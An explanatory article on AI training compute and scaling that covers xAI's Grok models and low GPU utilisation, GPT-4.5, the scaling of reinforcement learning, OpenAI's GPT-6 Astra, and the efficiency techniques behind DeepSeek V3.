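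Accounts of the launch sometimes misreported the tenfold figure. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* described it as a tenfold increase in total training compute over the previous version. That can't be right if the previous version means Grok 3. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which made it the largest known training run at the time but at most five times the size of Grok 3's.

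The estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is loose, and Epoch AI warns that it rests largely on public statements by xAI that are often vague. It also depends heavily on how efficiently the reinforcement learning ran. Generating attempts is slow in the same way as inference, so chip utilisation in this stage may be a third or a quarter of its level in pretraining. If xAI gave the two stages equal chip time, reinforcement learning would have added only about 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to the 3 × 10^26 of pretraining. It would then account for half the spending on chips but a quarter or less of the total of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

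Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost around $490 million, more than nine times its estimate for Meta's Llama 3, according to *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. This is far less than the hardware's $7 billion price because a training run uses the chips for months, while the chips last for years.

xAI introduced the model as the smartest AI in the world, as the headline of Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) records. For once the independent results came close to supporting the slogan. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, gave Grok 4 a score of 73, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 each. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, ARC Prize measured 15.9%, nearly twice the best previous result for a commercial model. So two years after its founding, xAI had the top-scoring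 model on both. It led the index for about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

### The rebuilding of xAI

After SpaceX took over xAI, the business became SpaceXAI. In March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up (Fortune, 2026). He compared this to an earlier upheaval at Tesla.

By then, six of xAI's twelve co-founders had left since January, and only two remained alongside Musk, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. Musk admitted at a conference that Grok trailed the models of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and promised to close the gap by the middle of the year. To do so, he hired two senior executives from Cursor, a startup that makes an AI coding tool. Some employees thought inadequate training data had left Grok far behind Anthropic's Claude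 Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to a Financial Times report cited in Futurism's *Back to One*.

If those employees were right, more chips would not have fixed the problem. A lab can use scaling laws to work out how many tokens to train on, but only on the assumption that the model learns something from them. A lab that wants to sell a coding agent needs examples of software work that are realistic and hard enough, and a way to check the results.

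The test scores fit this account. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave the April 2026 model 53 points, just above Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. By July, Artificial Analysis was using a revised index, on which Grok 4.3 scored only 38 and three models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 54. Grok 4.3 was also small, with about half a trillion parameters, while published figures for Grok 4 range from 1.7 to 3 trillion. xAI was one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but its flagship model was probably much smaller than the one it had launched nine months earlier, possibly because small models are cheaper to run.

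### Eleven percent utilisation

In spring 2026, The Information reported that utilisation across xAI's roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs had been around 11% in recent weeks. Its source had seen the figure in an internal memo that Business Insider had reported on earlier. A researcher at a rival lab said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%, but called 11% "appallingly low".

The chips were underused partly because researchers work in bursts. After running an experiment, they use the chips less while they study the results and decide what to try next. The network causes further losses when tens of thousands of GPUs have to synchronise, according to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's story. Some teams reportedly reran tests they had already finished to raise their usage figures. If so, part of the 11% was waste, and managers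 had been rewarding staff for keeping chips busy rather than for getting results.

Low utilisation is expensive. The worked example of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days assumed 35%. At 11% the same cluster delivers:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.11 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP

| Utilisation | FLOP in 90 days | Days needed for 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed to do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
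| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 79 | 87,500 |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 11% | 8.5 × 10^25 | 286 | 318,000 |

At 11% utilization, a lab would have to buy another 218,000 chips to finish on time. They would cost $7.4 billion at the H100's original price, about as much as all the hardware in Colossus had cost by March 2025. If the lab can't buy them, it has to train a smaller model. By the Chinchilla rule, 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for about 840 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, each a little over half of what the run at 35% would allow. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the reducible part of the loss is 23% higher than at 35%.

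For the whole fleet, 500,000 chips at 11% do as much useful arithmetic as 157,000 chips at 35%.

The 11% figure describes a few weeks in 2026 and a fleet more than twice the size of Colossus 1, so it doesn't show that xAI used Colossus 1 this inefficiently when it trained Grok 3. When Epoch AI estimates the compute of other developers, it assumes a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. A fleet that did only reinforcement learning would average 12.5% at the middle of that range, so the 11% might partly reflect a large share of reinforcement learning. But the company's rivals do a lot of reinforcement learning as well, and the researcher at one of them was still shocked. SpaceXAI also later rewrote its training software, which suggests that the old software hadn't worked well.

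### The recovery of 2026

The next few models were much better. Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July 2026, behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). It had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. With SpaceXAI's own coding software, it matched GPT-5.5 on a set of programming tests and cost $2.49 per task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 did slightly better but cost $11.80 per task. Musk had more or less kept his promise to close the gap in coding by mid-year.

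Grok 4.5's larger size brought a familiar trade-off of more correct answers but also more wrong ones. On a test of factual knowledge, it answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But among the questions each model didn't answer correctly, the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, called the hallucination rate, rose from 25% to 54%. As a result, wrong answers rose from about 16% of all questions to 26%. A customer who can't check the answers might prefer the smaller Grok 4.3.

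Grok 4.6 followed in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. It cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5. On long office tasks it needed about 53 turns, roughly half as many as Opus 5, but Opus 5 did the work better.

SiliconANGLE attributed the improvement to a longer training run that used an AI-generated dataset for reasoning and "high-quality engineering data". Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed. So Grok 4.6 was trained with more compute, but the engineers had also worked on the weakness that employees had complained about.

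Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) attributed SpaceX's and Meta's comebacks to spending on talent, infrastructure and acquisitions. It also quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who wouldn't say that they had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Both labs had stronger models that they had not yet released. By early September, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among the labs and SpaceXAI fourth.

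SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, and it remains the company's latest full release. Musk had predicted that it would exceed all the models available in August. *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026) reports that in July he gave its size as 2.1 trillion parameters. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI pretrained a new base model for it and used harder tasks and longer training during reinforcement learning. In the company's own tests, Grok 4.7 easily beat Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design but lost to GPT-6 Astra on chip design.

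### Did the scale pay off?

In September 2026, Musk answered his critics by saying that SpaceXAI had started years later than its rivals and was gaining faster. He is right about the later start, since xAI is eight years younger than OpenAI and two years younger than Anthropic. It had a leading model within two years, which it probably could not have done without Colossus. In 2023 it had no unusual method, and few customers and little proprietary data beyond what X could offer, but it had access to money and a founder who could get a cluster built in four months.

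The claim about gaining faster was true for part of 2026. SpaceXAI rose from 38 points to 61 between the end of April and the middle of August. Some of that speed came from being behind, since a follower can see which methods have worked for others. The starting score of 38 was also low for a company that had held first place the summer before. From July 2025 to April 2026, it fell behind while its stock of chips grew, which is hard to explain if a shortage of compute was holding it back.

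The recovery doesn't settle the matter either, because too many things changed at once. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI tripled the model's size, brought in people from Cursor, and worked with the startup on the new model. SpaceX then agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion, more than eight times the estimated cost of the hardware in Colossus in 2025. Cursor is a growing business as well as a research team, so the price reflects more than what SpaceXAI was missing, but SpaceX would not have agreed to it if it had believed chips were enough.

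Most likely, xAI reached the frontier through scale and failed to stay there because its research and engineering were weak. A lead in compute lasts only until rivals build their own clusters. After that, a lab with 11% utilisation and poor data spends more than its competitors on each improvement.

Musk seems to have reached a similar view, judging by the work he has given his engineers. Over six to eight months, they rewrote the software for training, reinforcement learning and inference in C and C++, which give close control over the hardware. Some had written software for SpaceX's Starlink satellites and Starship rocket, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The new code replaces JAX, a numerical library from Google, and SGLang, an open-source system for running models. If it could raise utilisation from 11% to 35%, SpaceXAI would gain roughly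 as much computing power as it would by tripling its chips.

The first model to depend on the new software is Grok 4.8, which Musk says has 2.5 trillion parameters. It entered reinforcement learning in November, later than planned, and Musk partly blamed the rewrite for the delay, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). He said its scores were rising but he was not yet impressed. Asked whether it could match Claude Opus 5.5, he said it was "not as good" and called Anthropic's model a masterpiece. Schock (2026) reported in *Grok 4.8* that, as of December 6, the model still had no official release date, price or benchmark results.

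In November 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the models underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, and gave it about a 10% chance of reaching artificial general intelligence. He planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In April 2026, he said Colossus 2 was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August, he said SpaceX would train Grok 5 on all the data the company had produced in 25 years, in the hope of making the world's best AI engineer. On November 10, he thought it should surpass Opus 5.5 and might be two or three months away. It had not been released by early December 2026.

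## GPT-4.5 and the turn to reinforcement learning

In February 2025, the same month as Grok 3, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), the model came from "scaling up compute and data", along with improvements to its design and training. OpenAI also trained it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, as with all its chatbots. Unlike some of OpenAI's existing models, though, GPT-4.5 did not work through a problem before answering, so it is the best public test of what a lab gets for spending more on pretraining alone.

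Each earlier generation of GPT had been much better than the one before at almost everything. TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* reports that some people in the industry were waiting for GPT-4.5 to see whether scaling still worked.

### About ten times GPT-4

OpenAI did not publish the size of the run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying the team was aiming for another tenfold jump. The team had to train across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute.

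Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that is 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so ten times GPT-4's compute is within the range. At a typical rent of about $2 per chip-hour, the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days imply a cost of around $430 million.

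A table Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 gives a much lower figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4's compute. This figure appears to be inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also can't be used to judge whether GPT-4.5 performed as well as its compute should have allowed, because the method would underestimate the compute of a model that performed badly for the amount it used.

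### What the compute bought

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and with o3-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (exams in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
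| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with a large gain in factual knowledge. Human testers preferred its answers 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question, which is a noticeable improvement but hardly a generational one. It did much worse than o3-mini, a far smaller model, at competition mathematics and fixing software bugs. But reasoning had not made knowledge redundant, since GPT-4.5 completed $186,125 worth of the freelance jobs and o3-mini completed $89,625.

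Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o understates the effect of scale. GPT-4o was already better than the original GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it used nearly twice as much compute. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, argues that GPT-4.5 is very impressive compared with the GPT-4 of March 2023 and disappointing only compared with newer models.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, tests whether scaling up pretraining still worked, using Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so differences in method should be small, and their scores show roughly how much extra pretraining compute improves performance. For a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, the trend predicted scores equal to or slightly lower than GPT-4.5's. This is good evidence that scaling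 had not stopped working, but some of GPT-4.5's gain must have come from the improvements OpenAI made to its data and methods over about two years.

### Too expensive to keep

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Lockwood calculated was 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra, released 18 months later, costs $10 and $50, though it probably took several times as much compute to train.

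When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it warned that it might not keep offering such an expensive model to developers. It announced 46 days later that it would withdraw the model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important things, and much cheaper and faster. In *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, OpenAI recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most purposes, and both cost $2 per million input tokens. Developers lost access on July 14, 2025, according to a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, where several users were sorry to see it go. The model stayed in ChatGPT until June 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users*.

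GPT-4.5 was a technical success, but few customers wanted it at the price. The main obstacle was running the model, since OpenAI had already paid for pretraining. A very large model is expensive every time someone uses it, and each month GPT-4.5 occupied chips that OpenAI wanted for other work.

### The dispute over a wall

The argument had started before GPT-4.5 came out. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman replied on X that "there is no wall".

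The best-known sceptic was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start the lab Safe Superintelligence. He had done as much as anyone to persuade OpenAI of the value of scale. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that pretraining as we know it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, though with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

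OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, drew the opposite conclusion from GPT-4.5. In The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, he said the model performed about as well as the company had expected, based on earlier results, from a tenfold increase in compute, which is why it was named GPT-4.5.

Chen meant that the improvement matched the forecast, while the sceptics were partly asking whether the forecast improvement was worth having. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI itself found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and regarded this as "a big disaster".

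Sutskever's point about data was a separate one, and GPT-4.5's results could not settle it, because a lab can run short of good text even if the scaling laws hold.

### Learning from answers a program can check

By then OpenAI had another way to spend compute. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version:

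1. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Each can run to 14,000 tokens, most of them reasoning.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The training software subtracts the average of the 16 scores. If four attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so each right attempt gets +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5.
4. An optimisation step makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less so. The size of the change depends on these adjusted scores, after some rescaling.

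If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the adjusted scores are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The lab therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

Most of the GPU time goes into generating the attempts. Each step in this set-up covers 48 problems, with 768 attempts and up to 11 million tokens. In a standard run, 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated attempts, while the other 16 did the training. Generation should take only a quarter of the arithmetic, by the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, but it needs more GPUs because inference runs far below a chip's peak speed.

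The resulting reasoning model generates a long chain of thought before it answers. Labs can therefore spend more compute on inference too, since the same model can often solve more problems with a longer chain of thought. Pretraining and reinforcement learning use compute once, before release, whereas a chain of thought 30 times as long multiplies the compute needed for every answer by about 30.

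### The o1 and o3 curves

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with two charts of its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The score rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute used for each answer in the other. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but each covered roughly a hundredfold range.

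In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how the score rose with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

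A later chart, from the launch of o3, covers o1's training and a further tenfold increase in training compute for o3. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as compute increased 10,000-fold, which fits Ord's estimate well. Both charts cover one kind of test, and OpenAI chose which results to show.

The early gains from reinforcement learning took relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o1 and o3 used 1% to 30% as much compute as pretraining their base models. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a lab can increase it tenfold and raise total training compute by only about 9%.

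### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

These gains took little compute, which explains why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though each earlier full generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a better use of money. Until late 2024, most language models had received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The new reasoning methods let a lab cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance.

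Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. A model with $20 million of pretraining could match it if the same $2 million were spent on the new methods. The saving varies between tests, and Epoch AI had little data to estimate it from.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and presumably got an even better model, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a big model, and good problems, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI did as much as it could with a smaller model.

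Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI also predicted that the pause would be short. By one estimate, the compute used for this later training was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, later training that starts at 1% to 30% of pretraining compute would match it in two to eight months. After that, another tenfold increase would require nearly ten times as much total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

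### A curve with a ceiling

Labs could use scaling laws to plan pretraining, but they had nothing comparable for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, tried to develop an equivalent, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. They compared design choices in runs of up to 4,000 GPU-hours, tested combinations of them at 16,000, and then ran their preferred recipe, ScaleRL, for 100,000.

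The share of held-back problems that the model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

**pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In the 16,000-hour runs, B was about 2 for ScaleRL. With that value, a model has made 90% of the gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. More compute after that barely raises the pass rate unless something else changes.

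Pretraining improves much more gradually than reinforcement learning. Under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. Loss and pass rate are different measures, since a pass rate cannot go above 100%, but in practice a lab can exhaust a particular reinforcement learning set-up quite quickly.

The S-curve and the power law become almost identical at high compute, but they differ in how well they predict the end of a run from its beginning. For the longest run, the researchers fitted both curves to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours. The power law predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the first 5,000 hours instead, it predicted a ceiling of 74%. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5% both times, and the model's actual score levelled off at about 65%.

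The ceiling depends on the recipe, the model and the problems, and the researchers could raise it. In their early set-up, calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, though the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place. Letting the model reason for 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. Larger batches also raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones.

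The most important result for the dispute over scaling came from a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its performance ceiling was much higher. Pretraining a larger model therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive, so a lab that treats the two as competing uses of its next dollar will underestimate the value of both.

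These experiments are still small by frontier standards, and the longest run would take about an hour on the chips that trained GPT-6 Astra. The main experiments also cover only mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a more recent study, examines how a lab should allocate the compute used to generate attempts. Khatri and colleagues had found that 8 attempts per problem worked about as well as 32 if the total number of attempts stayed the same, but thought this might change with much larger batches.

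### Ord's argument

Ord used the o1 and o3 curves to argue that reinforcement learning would soon stop being a practical way to improve models. He measured improvement in jumps between GPT generations, each of which took 100 times the pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggested that a lab would need about 1,000 times the inference compute to get the same improvement. Since reinforcement learning takes twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would need a millionfold increase in compute.

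Ord thought labs had already increased reinforcement learning compute roughly a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. The next millionfold increase would multiply the whole cost by a million. He calculated that doing this with Grok 4 would take five new data centers for every GPU in Colossus and five years of the world's electricity.

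Ord attributed the inefficiency to how little feedback reinforcement learning provides. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right. He estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

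Ord's preprint *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* predicts that most further gains from reinforcement learning will come from longer chains of thought, which use more compute at inference and so raise running costs. Ord thinks labs might get one more jump beyond GPT-5 from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. After that, they "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

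Ord's arithmetic is sound, and Epoch AI had independently concluded that the period when reinforcement learning could be scaled with little compute would be short. But his figure of a million assumes that a lab would hold the base model fixed and scale only reinforcement learning, which no lab would do. His essay treats pretraining as having stalled, whereas the results with Scout suggest that a lab should scale up both the base model and reinforcement learning. The slopes also describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, and Khatri and colleagues showed how much the method matters.

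He may also have set the date too early, because he read xAI's chart for Grok 4 as showing that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining. If the chart showed chip time rather than FLOP, reinforcement learning probably still accounted for a quarter or less of the FLOP.

### The results of 2026

OpenAI went back to large training runs with GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, Our World in Data estimated that Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is above the top of the range for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's prediction was right. Transformer had calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to stay on the old trend. Astra's total nearly reached that level 13 months after GPT-5 came out, so the trend had continued, but late.

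OpenAI's leaders now talk as if the dispute is over. In an interview for Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* in the spring of 2026, Greg Brockman said the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they can go all the way to artificial general intelligence. Axios reported that he called Astra a "generational leap" at its launch. OpenAI credits Astra to years of research and heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed. SpaceXAI also pretrained a new and larger base model for Grok 4.7, which it would have had little reason to do if pretraining had stopped improving models.

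The change is clearest on the ARC-AGI tests, which use unfamiliar puzzles so that a model cannot rely on what it has memorised. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and Grok 4 scored about 16% that July. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test that puts the model in small interactive games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also did well, scoring 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2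 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The same model scored both 70.3% and 100%, which is a reason to be cautious about such scores. Some of the rise since March may also reflect labs training on similar games once they knew what the test looked like. But it is hard to explain away a rise from almost nothing to 70% or more in eight months on a test designed to expose what models couldn't do.

These results refute the strong claim of late 2024 that the largest labs had hit a wall and would gain little from more compute. They also refute Ord's suggestion that labs might have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence. Sutskever was right that labs would not keep relying on pretraining alone. Every leading lab now adds large amounts of reinforcement learning, which took research to develop. But his division into an age of scaling and an age of research looks wrong, because the labs did the research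 and then scaled up the result.

Ord's slopes could still be correct, but OpenAI has not published the Astra training curves that would test them. His prediction that the next gains would be expensive has held up, since Astra needed OpenAI's largest training run. His point about inference is easier to check. Customers can choose how hard Astra thinks, and Artificial Analysis scores it at 43 points on its current index at the lowest setting, 52 at medium, 55 at the next two settings and 57 at the maximum. (The company has revised the index since it gave Grok 4.6 its 61 points.) Thinking longer helps, but about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the first step up, so customers who pay for the maximum setting get little more than those who choose medium.

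### What each gain costs

If renting a GB200 costs 2.5 times as much as renting an H100, in proportion to its speed, renting 100,000 GB200s for two to four months would cost between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion. That is about two to three times the estimate for GPT-4.5, but Astra is far more capable and costs a third as much or less per output token. On these figures, OpenAI got much better value from Astra's final run than from GPT-4.5's.

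But the final training run is a small part of the total cost. The $9 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2025 paid for the experiments that made later runs worthwhile, and outsiders can't tell how much of it to attribute to Astra. They also can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. For that, OpenAI would have to train a model with Astra's recipe on a tenth of the compute and publish the comparison. It probably has such models, since it used smaller ones to forecast GPT-4's results.

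According to PC Gamer, Jensen Huang says there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. Running them all would cost about four times as much per day as Astra's run did.

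## DeepSeek and training with less compute

The best evidence against brute-force scaling came from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with far fewer chips. In December 2024, two months before Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out, DeepSeek released V3, a model whose parameters anyone can download. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia GPUs, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). xAI used about fifty times as many to pretrain Grok 3.

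In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was roughly level with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it scored lower than both on factual questions in English and slightly lower than Claude on software engineering. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis got a similar result in *Are open models catching up*. V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5 on an average of four tests, scaled so that the best result of the period counts as 100.

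### The $5.6 million run

DeepSeek published the cost of each stage of training:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls. An H800 has the same peak speed for AI arithmetic but slower links to other chips.

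The chip-hours reported for V3 are believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token, so by the parameter rule its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half as much as LLaMA 3-70B took and around a ninetieth of the estimate for Grok 3. To finish in 2,664,000 chip-hours, the chips had to run at 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak, which is not unusually high.

DeepSeek said V3's training price covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes wages and assumes that DeepSeek rented its chips. Buying 2,048 of them at the H100's 2022 price would have cost about $70 million. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the cost table doesn't include that model's training.

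At the same rental price, GPT-4.5's final training run probably cost around $430 million, or 77 times as much as V3's. GPT-4.5 was the better model, scoring 71.4% on the advanced science test GPQA, compared with 59.1% for V3.

### Where the savings came from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its parameters are in many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts in a layer and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. A shared part of the layer also processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. If every token used all of them, training on the same text would take about 18 times as much arithmetic.

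The real compute saving is much smaller than 18-fold, because a model that used all its parameters for every token would also perform better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gain from a mixture of experts at about twofold, based on earlier studies.

The design also adds network traffic, because the experts are on different servers and tokens have to be sent between them. DeepSeek found that these transfers would take about as long as the calculations. It limited each token to four servers and scheduled the transfers for one batch of text during the calculations for another, which hid nearly all the delay. It also had to keep the router from overusing a few experts while the chips holding the others sat idle. After each training step, the software made overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and underused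 ones slightly more likely.

V3 also saves memory. A language model uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next one, and it stores numbers about each so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a long conversation, these numbers can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 stores them in compressed form and expands them when needed. A chip can then serve more conversations at once, so this matters more to the cost of running V3 than to the $5.6 million estimate for training it.

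To speed up training, DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which cover only a narrow range of values. When software shrinks a whole table of numbers to fit that range, a single very large entry pushes the rest toward zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so an outlier affects only its own group.

The H800 also rounded running totals too coarsely, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the totals to more precise circuits after every 128 terms and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

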